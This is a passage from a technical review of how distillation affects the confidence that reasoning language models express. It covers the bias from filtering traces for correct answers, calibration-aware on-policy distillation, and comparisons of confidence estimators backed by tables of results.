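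A teacher could instead write its confidence at the end of each trace, for example as "Confidence: 0.6". But as *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) points out, ordinary fine-tuning gives every token the same weight, so a long trace dilutes the training signal from the few tokens that state the confidence. In a trace of 5,355 tokens, the average length of DeepSeek's samples, a five-token statement would make up about 0.1% of the terms in the loss.

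### What the filter removes

Suppose that a teacher writes 100 traces that state 90% confidence, of which 90 are right, and 100 that state 30%, of which 30 are right. The teacher is perfectly calibrated, with an average confidence and an accuracy of 60%. The final-answer filter keeps 90 traces from the confident group and 30 from the doubtful one. The average stated confidence of these 120 traces is

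$$\frac{90\times 0.9+30\times 0.3}{120}=0.75$$

A student that copies this mixture of statements but is right only half the time is overconfident by 25 points. The difference in ability accounts for 10 of those points, since even the unfiltered statements averaged 60%, and the filter accounts for the other 15.

The same calculation works for any calibrated teacher. The filter keeps a trace with stated confidence c with probability c, so the average after filtering is

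$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[c^2]}{\mathbb{E}[c]}=\bar c+\frac{\text{Var}(c)}{\bar c}$$

where c̄ is the average before filtering. In the example, the variance is 0.09, and 0.6 + 0.09/0.6 = 0.75. For a given average, the distortion is greatest for a teacher whose confidence varies widely, which is also the teacher whose confidence is most informative.

A developer could avoid the shift by sampling until every question has a correct trace and keeping only one correct trace per question. If the teacher's confidence depends only on the question, half of the kept traces would still state 30%. But every kept trace would be right, whether it stated 30% or 90%, so the student would never see a low-confidence answer turn out wrong. A student that learned to match its confidence to the outcomes in this data would always state 100%.

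Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, avoid this problem by keeping wrong responses when they train a model on its own text. They train the stated confidence on all responses but the reasoning only on correct ones, so the model can learn to state low confidence in its errors without learning to repeat them. Before this training, they sampled ten responses per mathematics question from each of three open models. All three models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses and mostly repeated a few high values, even when they were wrong.

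### The student's own chance of success

Even a complete and unfiltered record of the teacher's confidence would describe the wrong model. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, define the resulting error as the calibration-transfer gap. They start with an estimator R̂ that reads a partial or finished trace h and predicts the probability of success. The estimator is calibrated for the teacher, so the teacher succeeds in 80% of the cases that score 0.8. The gap is the estimator's largest error when it scores the student's traces instead:

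$$\Delta(S)=\sup_{c}\left|\,\Pr\nolimits_S\!\left(\text{success}\mid \hat R(h)=c\right)-c\,\right|$$

Here sup means the largest value over all confidence levels c, and the subscript S means that the student writes the traces. If the student succeeds in only half of the cases with a confidence of 0.8, the gap is at least 30 percentage points.

The teacher's confidence can fail to carry over in two ways. A weaker student may fail to finish a partial solution that the teacher would have completed. It may also make mistakes that the teacher rarely makes, and so reach situations where nobody has tested the confidence estimator. On-policy distillation might reduce this mismatch, because the student trains on text it wrote itself. But in a collection of 120 papers, mostly about models that act over many steps, Lin and colleagues found none that measured whether predictions of overall success stay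 calibrated on the student's own runs.

### When the teacher sees more than the student

On-policy distillation can also train the student directly on confidence it has no basis for. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, analysed a common version in which one model is both teacher and student. As the student, the model sees only a question x. As the teacher, it also sees helpful material z, such as a worked solution or one of its own successful attempts. The student writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence statement y, and training reduces the reverse divergence between the two sets of token probabilities:

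$$\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x,z,y_{<t})\big)$$

The training loss is summed over the tokens, including those that state the confidence. Let μ(x) be the model's probability of success given only the question x, and μ_T(x, z) its probability when it also has the extra material z. If μ(x) is 40% and μ_T(x, z) is 95%, then a reasonable confidence is 95% for the teacher, which has z, and 40% for the student, which doesn't. But the loss pushes the student towards stating 95%.

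Zhang and colleagues prove three results about this mismatch, one of which is that no rule based on x alone can reproduce μ_T(x, z) if μ_T varies with z. Suppose half of the worked solutions raise the chance of success to 95% and the other half are confusing and lower it to 25%. A student that can't see which kind the teacher received minimizes its squared error by predicting the average, 60%. The proof equates this average with μ(x), which is valid only if the extra material leaves the average chance of success unchanged.

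Another result drops that condition, because developers choose material that helps. The teacher's average chance of success is then higher than the student's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\mu_T(x,z)\right]>\mu(x)$$

A student that matches the teacher's confidence will therefore be overconfident on average. This follows almost immediately from assuming that the material helps, so the theorem adds little to the informal argument.

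The remaining result concerns entropy, a measure of how spread out a model's choices are. If A stands for the reasoning, then

$$H(A\mid X,Z)=H(A\mid X)-I(A;Z\mid X)$$

where I is the information that the extra material provides about the reasoning. For example, a model might choose an algebraic solution 55% of the time and a geometric one 45%, an entropy of 0.99 bits. With an algebraic solution in its prompt, it might choose algebra 95% of the time, an entropy of 0.29 bits. Training pushes the student towards the narrower distribution. The proof doesn't establish that a model with a narrower choice of methods will also state a higher confidence, which is a question for experiments.

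Another, simpler cause is that the teacher can copy its confidence score from the prompt without judging anything. The researchers print a teacher prompt for one of their two training methods, and its worked example ends with "Confidence: 1.0".

When the teacher is a separate, stronger model, its greater knowledge has the same role as the extra material. The analogy is imperfect because a student can learn some of the teacher's knowledge through training, but it will never be given a worked solution to a new question.

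### Replacing the confidence tokens

Zhang and colleagues propose a repair, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), that keeps the teacher's guidance on the reasoning and changes only the confidence. The student answers each training question K times without extra material, and a checker marks each answer. The share of right answers estimates the student's real chance of success:

$$\hat\mu(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(x,a_k)$$

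where R is 1 if answer a_k is right and 0 otherwise. If five of eight answers are right, the program writes 0.625 over the confidence in the student's text and over the one in the teacher's prompt. Distillation then continues as usual. The program measures the success rate again as training proceeds, so the target rises as the student improves.

The final setup used eight attempts per question (K = 8). A single attempt gives only 0 or 1 as a target, and students trained with four or fewer attempts remained overconfident. Eight attempts still give a rough estimate of the success rate, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. One of the two training methods already samples several attempts per question, so the fix requires no extra text with that method.

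*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) had already used a model's measured accuracy as its confidence label, and trained only the confidence tokens. CaOPD uses the same kind of label and also distills the reasoning.

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on a test of choosing the right software tool for a request. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The overconfidence gap is average stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

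| Test and training | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence gap | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, before training | 31.0% | 89.7% | +58.7 | 0.587 |
| Science, distilled with worked examples | 49.1% | 97.2% | +48.1 | 0.486 |
| Science, the same with CaOPD | 50.0% | 38.2% | −11.8 | 0.266 |
| Science, distilled with successful attempts | 80.6% | 93.5% | +12.9 | 0.157 |
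| Science, the same with CaOPD | 80.3% | 77.0% | −3.3 | 0.141 |
| Tools, before training | 64.7% | 97.1% | +32.4 | 0.324 |
| Tools, distilled with worked examples | 67.6% | 99.6% | +32.0 | 0.321 |
| Tools, the same with CaOPD | 70.6% | 69.9% | −0.7 | 0.228 |
| Tools, distilled with successful attempts | 66.2% | 97.3% | +31.1 | 0.298 |
| Tools, the same with CaOPD | 70.9% | 65.2% | −5.7 | 0.133 |

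CaOPD lowered the calibration error in every comparison and barely reduced accuracy, but it did not make the model well calibrated. With worked examples on the tool test, average stated confidence and accuracy differ by only 0.7 points, but the calibration error is still 0.228, so the model must be overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others. On the science test, the corresponding student was underconfident: its stated confidence averaged 38.2%, but it got half of the questions right.

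The method needs a way to check answers. Where none exists, the paper suggests comparing each of the student's answers with one the model writes when it can see the extra material. With this substitute, the calibration error for Qwen3-8B trained on worked examples was 0.271 on science and 0.240 on tools, nearly as low as with a real checker.

### Whether distillation made overconfidence worse

Zhang and colleagues' results on the trained tasks don't support their conclusion that ordinary on-policy distillation makes overconfidence worse. On the science questions, distillation with worked examples raised Qwen3-8B's stated confidence by 7.5 points and its accuracy by 18.1 points, so the overconfidence gap shrank by 10.6 points. Stated confidence rose and the gap narrowed in all eight combinations of model, test and training method, though the gap sometimes narrowed by less than a point.

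The claim is better supported when a student trains on one task and is tested on the other. In all four of these cases, distillation with worked examples widened the gap. It grew by 8.1 points for Olmo when it trained on tools and was tested on science, and by less than one point in the other three cases. Accuracy on the unfamiliar task fell or barely improved, so it did little to offset the high confidence.

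Distillation can also make confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Before training, Qwen3-8B's confidence was strictly higher for the right answer in 39.6% of pairs of right and wrong answers on the tool test. After distillation with worked examples, this fell to 8.5%, because its stated confidence was close to 100% every time and ties count as failures. CaOPD raised it to 55.5%. The same measure improved after ordinary distillation in six of the eight combinations, so this loss was not typical.

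CaOPD's benefits did not always carry over to a new task. After training on tools, Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.358 on science, well below the original model's 0.587. But after training on science, its stated confidence on the tool test was 95.4% and its accuracy was 64.7%, so it was hardly better calibrated than the original model.

The researchers also gave the chemistry questions to 12 larger models, all from early 2026 or before, and found most of them overconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 99.7% confidence on average and was right 71.9% of the time. But Claude Opus 4.6's average confidence matched its accuracy, at 83.8%, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident. The developers of the commercial models haven't disclosed enough about their training to show whether distillation caused these differences.

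### Confidence before and after a separate teacher's traces

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems: fine-tuning on a teacher's correct traces, on-policy distillation, and reinforcement learning. The teacher was a separate, larger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with no extra material in its prompt.

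The researchers measured each model's confidence by how concentrated its token probabilities were, starting just before it wrote its first token, rather than by asking the model to state it. They calculated the probability that a problem the model could solve by majority vote scored higher than one it could not. This probability is 0.5 if the score carries no information about which problems the model can solve.

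| Model | Average of four tests | MATH-500 only |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.594 | 0.613 |
| Fine-tuned on correct traces | 0.526 | 0.580 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 0.734 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 0.255 |

Fine-tuning on filtered traces left the model's initial confidence almost useless for predicting difficulty. This fits the filtering argument, but the experiment had no student trained on unfiltered traces, so it can't isolate the filter's effect. The traces may also open similarly for every problem, which would make the first token a poor guide to difficulty. The averages are imprecise because two of the four tests have only 30 problems each.

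On-policy distillation made the student's initial confidence more informative, perhaps because the student trained on the teacher's full probabilities instead of single samples. Later in the trace, however, it could be more confident on wrong attempts than on right ones. The fine-tuned student's confidence was uninformative at the start but useful during the reasoning. Li and colleagues cut off attempts whose confidence dropped, which saved 70% of the tokens and raised the fine-tuned student's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 18.8% to 26.9%.

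### Whether hesitant wording reflects internal confidence

People who read a trace see its wording, not its token probabilities. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether the two agree. For each step s of a trace, they compared the decisiveness of the wording, D, with an estimate of the model's internal confidence, C, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

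$$F(s)=1-|D(s)-C(s)|$$

A step worded with "probably" might have a decisiveness of 0.69. If the internal confidence is 0.90, the match F is 0.79. The researchers averaged F over the steps of each trace, then over the range of confidence the model used. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the decisiveness of the wording.

The study estimated a model's internal confidence in three ways: from its hidden states and token probabilities together, from how concentrated the token probabilities were, and from how often ten new versions of a step agreed with the original. It tested seven models on five sets of questions in mathematics, science, law, multi-step stories and expert knowledge, using 756 to 1,000 questions from each set.

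A model whose wording matches its internal confidence can still be poorly calibrated, because F doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a student trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, answered 62.8% of the AIME questions correctly but only 6.3% of those in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Its decisiveness fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. Its internal confidence on the expert questions was between 0.65 and 0.73, depending on the estimator, so the two matched fairly well, but both were far too high.

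To see what changes when a student learns from reasoning traces, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a separate teacher. The internal confidence in this table comes from the hidden-state estimator:

| Model and test | Decisiveness before → after | Internal confidence before → after | Match before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.819 → 0.694 |
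| Llama-3.1-8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.821 → 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.914 → 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.884 → 0.642 |

The students' wording became much more hesitant after training, but their internal confidence hardly changed. They seem to have copied the teacher's expressions of doubt without its underlying uncertainty. The token-based estimator also showed a worse match in all four cases.

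The rating method probably exaggerates this effect. The judge's instructions include an example that gives two questions to the reader a decisiveness score of 0.011. A long trace contains many questions and remarks such as "Wait, should I check n = 2?", which lower the average even if the model's confidence in its answer is high. These remarks may be plans for the next step rather than signs of doubt about the result.

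Another comparison had the opposite result. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B share a base model, but the version trained on DeepSeek's traces was more decisive and had lower token-based confidence. Its match on Humanity's Last Exam was 0.785, against 0.546 for Qwen3-8B. The student also differed from its teacher. The full DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate on the two tests where the researchers compared them, but it was less decisive and had lower internal confidence.

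The estimators often disagreed about the same traces. Across whole traces, the correlation between decisive wording and internal confidence was 0.63 with the token-based estimator and only 0.10 with resampling. The choice of estimator even changed which model came out ahead:

| Average match over five tests | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states and token probabilities | 0.771 | 0.734 |
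| Concentration of token probabilities | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Agreement between resampled steps | 0.660 | 0.674 |

Part of the disagreement comes from scaling. The raw token-based score has no upper limit, so the researchers divided it by 8, a value chosen from preliminary tests, and capped the result at 1. A different divisor would change every match based on that estimator. The drop in decisiveness after training on traces doesn't depend on these choices, so it is firmer evidence than any particular value of F.

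### When calibration improves after distillation

Some students are better calibrated after learning from traces. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) compared Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters that were fine-tuned on ordinary data with ones fine-tuned on long reasoning traces. The models trained on traces were more accurate on reasoning tasks, and their stated confidence had a lower calibration error. Expected calibration error also fell after distillation in the medical audit, although the student's reasoning steps became less reliable.

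Calibration can improve without the student learning anything about its own limits. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every question. If its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, its expected calibration error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, although its confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers. Much the same happened in the on-policy experiments, where confidence stayed high and accuracy rose towards it.

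Conversely, a student's wording can match its internal confidence less closely even as the confidence number it states at the end becomes more accurate. F compares the model's wording with its internal confidence, while calibration error compares its stated confidence with results, so an improvement in one is not evidence against a decline in the other. *Thinking Out Loud* reports a trade-off of this kind, in which fine-tuning on traces improved calibration but may also have obscured signals that would help predict which answers are wrong.

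## Estimating confidence in a finished chain

The wording of a trace is a poor guide to how likely it is to be right, so researchers estimate that probability in other ways. Some methods use the probabilities the model gave to its tokens as it wrote. Others read the model's internal activity, compare the trace with further attempts at the same problem, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

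An estimate can address three different questions: whether the final answer is right, whether a particular step is right, and whether the whole chain is sound. Suppose that a shop raises an $80 price by 25% and then cuts the new price by 25%. Asked for the final price, a model writes:

1. 25% of $80 is $20, so the price rises to $100.
2. The shop then takes off the same 25%, which is $20.
3. $100 − $20 = $80, so the final price is $80.

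The second step is wrong, because 25% of $100 is $25 and the correct final price is $75. The third step is a valid subtraction, so a method that judges each step on its own should give it high confidence, even though the answer is wrong.

If c_i is the probability that step i is valid given that all earlier steps are, then the probability that the first k steps are all valid is

$$g_k=\prod_{i=1}^{k}c_i$$

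A chain that contains an error can still reach the right answer (a "flawed positive"), so final answers can be right more often than chains are sound. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) reports an experiment in which a model judge flagged an error in 231 of 2,052 traces with right answers.

In distillation, a developer who knows the correct answer has already filtered out the chains that get it wrong, but still doesn't know whether the steps in the remaining chains are right. But researchers have built and tested most confidence estimators to predict whether the final answer is correct.

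| Method | What it estimates | Access needed | Extra text to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Final answer, indirectly | Token probabilities | None |
| Confidence carried from step to step | The chain so far | Token probabilities and internal activity | None |
| Trained probe | Final answer or step, depending on its training labels | Internal activity and labelled traces | None |
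| Agreement among samples | Final answer | Text | Several full traces |
| Resampling a step | Single step | Text, and a way to continue a partial trace | Several continuations per step |
| Stated confidence | Whatever the prompt asks about | Text | A few tokens |

### Ranking and calibration

Expected calibration error and the Brier score compare confidence with accuracy. A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), looks only at ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

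$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_R\,n_W}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in W}\left(\mathbf{1}[p_i>p_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[p_i=p_j]\right)$$

R and W are the sets of right and wrong answers, n_R and n_W are their sizes, and p denotes the scores. An uninformative score gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

The ten answers used earlier to introduce calibration show the difference. Four of the five answers in the more confident group were right, as were two of the five in the less confident group. With confidence levels of 90% and 60%, 12 of the 24 pairs of right and wrong answers are in the correct order, 10 are tied and 2 are reversed, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Levels of 80% and 40% give the same AUROC but lower the calibration error from 0.15 to 0. Levels of 9% and 6% also give an AUROC of 0.71, with a calibration error of 0.525. A method can therefore rank answers well and still be badly calibrated.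 It can also be well calibrated without ranking answers at all, since stating 60% for every answer gives a calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

A developer with labelled examples can fix calibration by replacing each score with the accuracy observed at that score. Ranking is harder to fix, because a correction that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change AUROC.

A score can also get a high AUROC just by separating easy questions from hard ones. A developer choosing among several traces for one question needs the within-problem AUROC, which compares the scores of right and wrong answers to the same question.

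### Token probabilities

The joint probability of a trace is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the trace gets longer. At 97% per token, a 100-token trace has a joint probability of about 5%, and a 1,000-token trace has less than one in a trillion. Most methods therefore use some kind of average.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, measure the model's confidence at position t from the k most likely tokens:

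$$C_t=-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_t(j)$$

The value is high when one token dominates, because the others then have very small probabilities and very negative logarithms. With k = 2, a split of 99% to 1% gives 2.3 and an even split gives 0.7. The value doesn't depend on which token the model wrote, so an unlikely token still gets a high value if another token dominated at that position.

An average over a whole trace can hide one weak stretch that ruins the solution. Fu and colleagues therefore average over a sliding window G, typically of 2,048 tokens, which they call group confidence:

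$$C_G=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t\in G}C_t$$

A trace's score can be its lowest group confidence, the mean of the lowest 10% of its groups, or its tail confidence, the average over its last 2,048 tokens. In one test, the researchers sampled 512 traces per problem, kept the 10% with the highest tail confidence, and let those traces vote, with more confident traces counting for more. The table gives accuracy in percent on the 2025 AIME and on HMMT, a harder student competition:

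| Model and test | Single trace | Majority of 512 | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, AIME | 76.9 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, HMMT | 58.1 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 71.7 | 80.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 51.9 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME | 91.8 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT | 78.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

The first model, a student trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, gained the most. Selection barely helped Qwen3-32B and lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on HMMT. Each test has 30 problems, so the largest gain is about four problems and the loss is about one.

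Some of what group confidence measures may be the length of the trace. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 traces for each of 500 problems from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small student of DeepSeek-R1. The within-problem AUROC of three scores was:

| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
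| Lowest group confidence with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once the effect of length is removed, the confidence score does no better than chance. This is partly because confidence drifts slowly over a trace, and a longer trace has more opportunities to drift low, so its minimum tends to be lower. When Mallappa extended the measured part of single traces from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the minimum fell by 0.74 on MATH-500. With each trace's confidence values shuffled, which destroys the slow drift, the minimum fell by only 0.15.

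In the same data, confidence drops sharply at words such as "wait" and recovers over about 50 tokens. These dips are hard to interpret because they have the same shape in right and wrong traces, and wrong traces contain only slightly more of these words.

This evidence comes from one small model on fairly easy problems, and larger models on harder problems may behave differently. Many of the model's traces were shorter than the 2,048-token window, including three-quarters of those that answered a GSM8K problem, and for these the "lowest group" is the average of the whole trace. Still, a developer can rank traces by length without extra computation, so a confidence score is worth using only if it ranks them better than length does.

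*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) scores a trace by its least probable 10% of tokens. Using the average log-probability of all tokens instead barely changed the method's rankings (a correlation of 0.983), while using agreement among sampled answers changed them more (0.80). The exact formula applied to token probabilities may therefore matter less than whether confidence is estimated from token probabilities or from sampling.

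### Carrying confidence from step to step

An error in an early step makes later steps unreliable even if the model writes them fluently. *Recurrent Confidence Chain* (2026) accounts for this by giving each step a local confidence q_i and combining it with the confidence carried over from the steps before:

$$p_1=q_1,\qquad p_i=\delta q_i+(1-\delta)\,p_{i-1}$$

A step's local confidence is a weighted average of its token probabilities, with more weight on tokens closely connected to the previous step. The number δ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the influence of earlier steps on the score fades.

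The score is an average, so it can rise again after a bad step even if the argument never repairs that step. Suppose δ is 0.3 and every step has a local confidence of 0.95 except one, at 0.2. The carried confidence falls to 0.73 at the bad step but is back to 0.91 five steps later. If the later steps depend on the bad one, the chain is no sounder than before. The product g_k never rises again after a bad step, but it needs accurate probabilities for every step, and small errors in them add up over a long chain.

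### Probes trained on hidden states

As a model reads and writes, each of its layers represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict correctness from these numbers. The simplest kind, used in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), has a single linear layer:

$$\hat p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

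where h is the hidden state, w and b are learned numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. It costs almost nothing to run once trained. What it estimates depends on its labels. A probe trained on final answers predicts final answers, and finding bad steps requires labelled steps, which are expensive. A probe can also learn features of its training questions that have nothing to do with sound reasoning, and then fail on a new subject.

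### Agreement among samples

If a model answers the same question N times, the share of attempts that give an answer a is a natural estimate of confidence in it:

$$\text{Conf}(a)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]$$

The method needs only text, but ten samples take ten times as much compute as one. It also compares only the final answers, so two attempts with incompatible arguments count as agreeing if they end in the same number.

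Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, use the steps as well. They turn the sampled traces into a graph that runs from the question through the steps to the answers, and an auxiliary model links steps from different traces that mean the same thing. One of their scores is the share of all paths through the graph that end at a given answer:

$$\text{Conf}(a)=\frac{|\text{paths}(Q\to a)|}{\sum_{a'}|\text{paths}(Q\to a')|}$$

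If two of three traces answer $75 and one answers $80, simple agreement gives $75 a confidence of 2/3. If the two $75 traces share their first step, a path can start in one and cross to the other, which makes four paths to $75 and one to $80 and raises the confidence to 4/5. A second version merges equivalent steps and gives more weight to paths through steps that many traces share. Both versions depend on dividing the traces into sensible steps and matching those steps correctly, since one false match creates paths that no trace followed.

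Resampling can also test a single step. In the method used by Gani and colleagues, the question and all earlier steps stay fixed, and a judge compares ten new versions of the step with the original. With up to 20 steps per trace and 200 tokens per new version, this can take 40,000 tokens for one trace. The result measures whether a step is stable, not whether it is right. A valid alternative step may count as disagreement, and if the fixed part already contains an error, all ten new versions may build on it and agree.

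If the correct answers are known, a developer can compare a trace's steps with traces that reached the right answer. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) identifies what those correct traces have in common and gives low confidence to steps that depart from it. The method uses only text, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals. But some of the correct traces reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, so a shortcut that many of them share could look like sound reasoning.

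### Stated confidence

The method that takes the least compute is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The model can be asked about the answer, a step or the whole chain, though nearly all studies ask about the answer. A related score, P(True), is the probability that the model gives to the token for "true" when a second prompt asks whether the finished answer is true or false. Computing this score requires access to token probabilities.

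Michael and colleagues also tested stated confidence on questions whose true probabilities are known from life tables, such as the chance that a guess at a person's age at death is correct to within five years. Five reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for six ordinary chat models. Claude Haiku 3's stated confidence averaged 79.8% when its guesses had a 53.0% chance of being close enough. Reasoning models can evidently give sensible probabilities when the uncertainty lies in the question, which is a different task from judging whether their own argument contains a mistake.

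### Three estimates of one chain

Suppose two models both wrote the chain about the shop. In the second step, the first model almost always subtracts $20. The second model does so four times in ten and otherwise subtracts the correct $25. Both models give every token in the chain a probability of 97%, except that the second model gives the wrong amount 40%. The second step has 16 tokens, so the second model's average token probability for that step is (15 × 0.97 + 0.40)/16, or 0.93. With δ at 0.5, the carried confidence at the end of the chain is 0.97 for the first model and 0.96 for the second. Suppose also that both models, when asked whether $80 is correct, give "true" a probability of 35%.

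| Confidence in the answer of $80 | Model that repeats the mistake | Model that makes it four times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Carried step confidence | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Agreement over ten samples | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| P(True) | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Token averages barely reflect the second model's doubt, because it affects only one token out of many. Agreement between samples shows it clearly. But agreement gives the first model's wrong answer complete confidence, and more samples would not correct this bias. Linking equivalent steps doesn't help either, because the traces share the same wrong step. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Confidence via Topological and Dirichlet Risk Analysis* (2025), which measures how tightly sampled traces cluster, acknowledges that traces can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

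Of the scores in this example, only P(True) gives warning about the first model. It does so because the example assumes that the model recognises the mistake when it looks again, which models often fail to do.

### Comparisons on the same traces

The largest comparison is by Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* They collected 347,496 traces from six open reasoning models with about 4 to 33 billion parameters. The estimators learned from ten sets of questions and faced six others, covering mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. The figures are averages over models and test sets:

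| What the estimator uses | AUROC | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 | 0.307 |
| Hidden states, one section of the trace at a time | 0.598 | 0.197 | 0.251 |
| Token-probability statistics | 0.639 | 0.178 | 0.222 |
| Hidden states from the whole trace, in sequence | 0.653 | 0.165 | 0.222 |
| Hidden states from the whole trace, as a graph | 0.659 | 0.154 | 0.217 |
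| The text of the trace | 0.672 | 0.160 | 0.217 |
| The text and its division into sections | 0.670 | 0.148 | 0.211 |

None of these methods ranks answers well. The best one has an AUROC of 0.672, which means it ranks a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time. Stated confidence was the worst calibrated, and more elaborate networks did not reliably beat simple ones. On one set of medical questions, almost every method's confidence was nearly unrelated to accuracy.

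Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that ranking and calibration have a persistent trade-off. Their averages give this only limited support, because the best-calibrated method trails the best-ranking one by 0.002 in AUROC, far less than the variation between models. There is stronger evidence that none of the methods scores high.

The researchers left out agreement among samples because of its cost. Zhang and colleagues did include it, in a test with two ordinary models, Gemma-2-9B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On MATH-500:

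| Method | Gemma AUROC | Gemma calibration error | Llama AUROC | Llama calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.609 | 0.356 | 0.640 | 0.312 |
| Stated confidence | 0.616 | 0.335 | 0.655 | 0.284 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.753 | 0.216 | 0.793 | 0.182 |
| Share of paths | 0.809 | 0.166 | 0.835 | 0.158 |
| Weighted paths | 0.815 | 0.155 | 0.840 | 0.104 |

Sampling clearly beat the methods that ask the model to rate itself, and results on science and logic questions followed the same pattern. On this test, using the graph raises AUROC by about five or six points over simple agreement. These models write short, clearly separated steps, but matching steps across traces of several thousand tokens would be much harder.

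The best low-compute method also varies by model. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, scored answers given without reasoning, not finished chains, to decide which questions needed a full trace. For gpt-oss-20b, the most useful signals were the answer's average token probability and the gap between its two most likely tokens, while P(True) often did worse than choosing at random. For Qwen3-32B, P(True) was the best method. For Qwen3-8B, no method consistently beat random choice. These results suggest that an estimator chosen on one model may not work well on another.

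All three comparisons check confidence against the final answer, so they don't show whether a method can separate sound traces from flawed positives.

### How confidence changes over a trace

A single average discards the order of events. Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, keep it by describing the sequence of step confidences with logical formulas. One formula might require that confidence stay above a threshold μ from step a to step b. Its score is the narrowest margin by which the trace meets the requirement:

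$$\rho=\min_{a\le t\le b}(s_t-\mu)$$

where s_t is the average token probability in step t. If three steps have confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90 and μ is 0.85, the score is −0.05. The method searches labelled traces for formulas that separate right answers from wrong ones, adjusts their thresholds to each question, and converts the scores into a probability. Formulas typical of wrong answers carried over between tasks better than formulas typical of right ones.

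The results below are for Qwen3-8B on CLadder, a test of causal reasoning, and BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of difficult tasks:

| Method | CLadder calibration error | CLadder Brier score | BIG-Bench Hard calibration error | BIG-Bench Hard Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.200 | 0.230 | 0.339 | 0.354 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.197 | 0.217 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.223 | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.227 |
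| Confidence over time | 0.035 | 0.172 | 0.052 | 0.224 |

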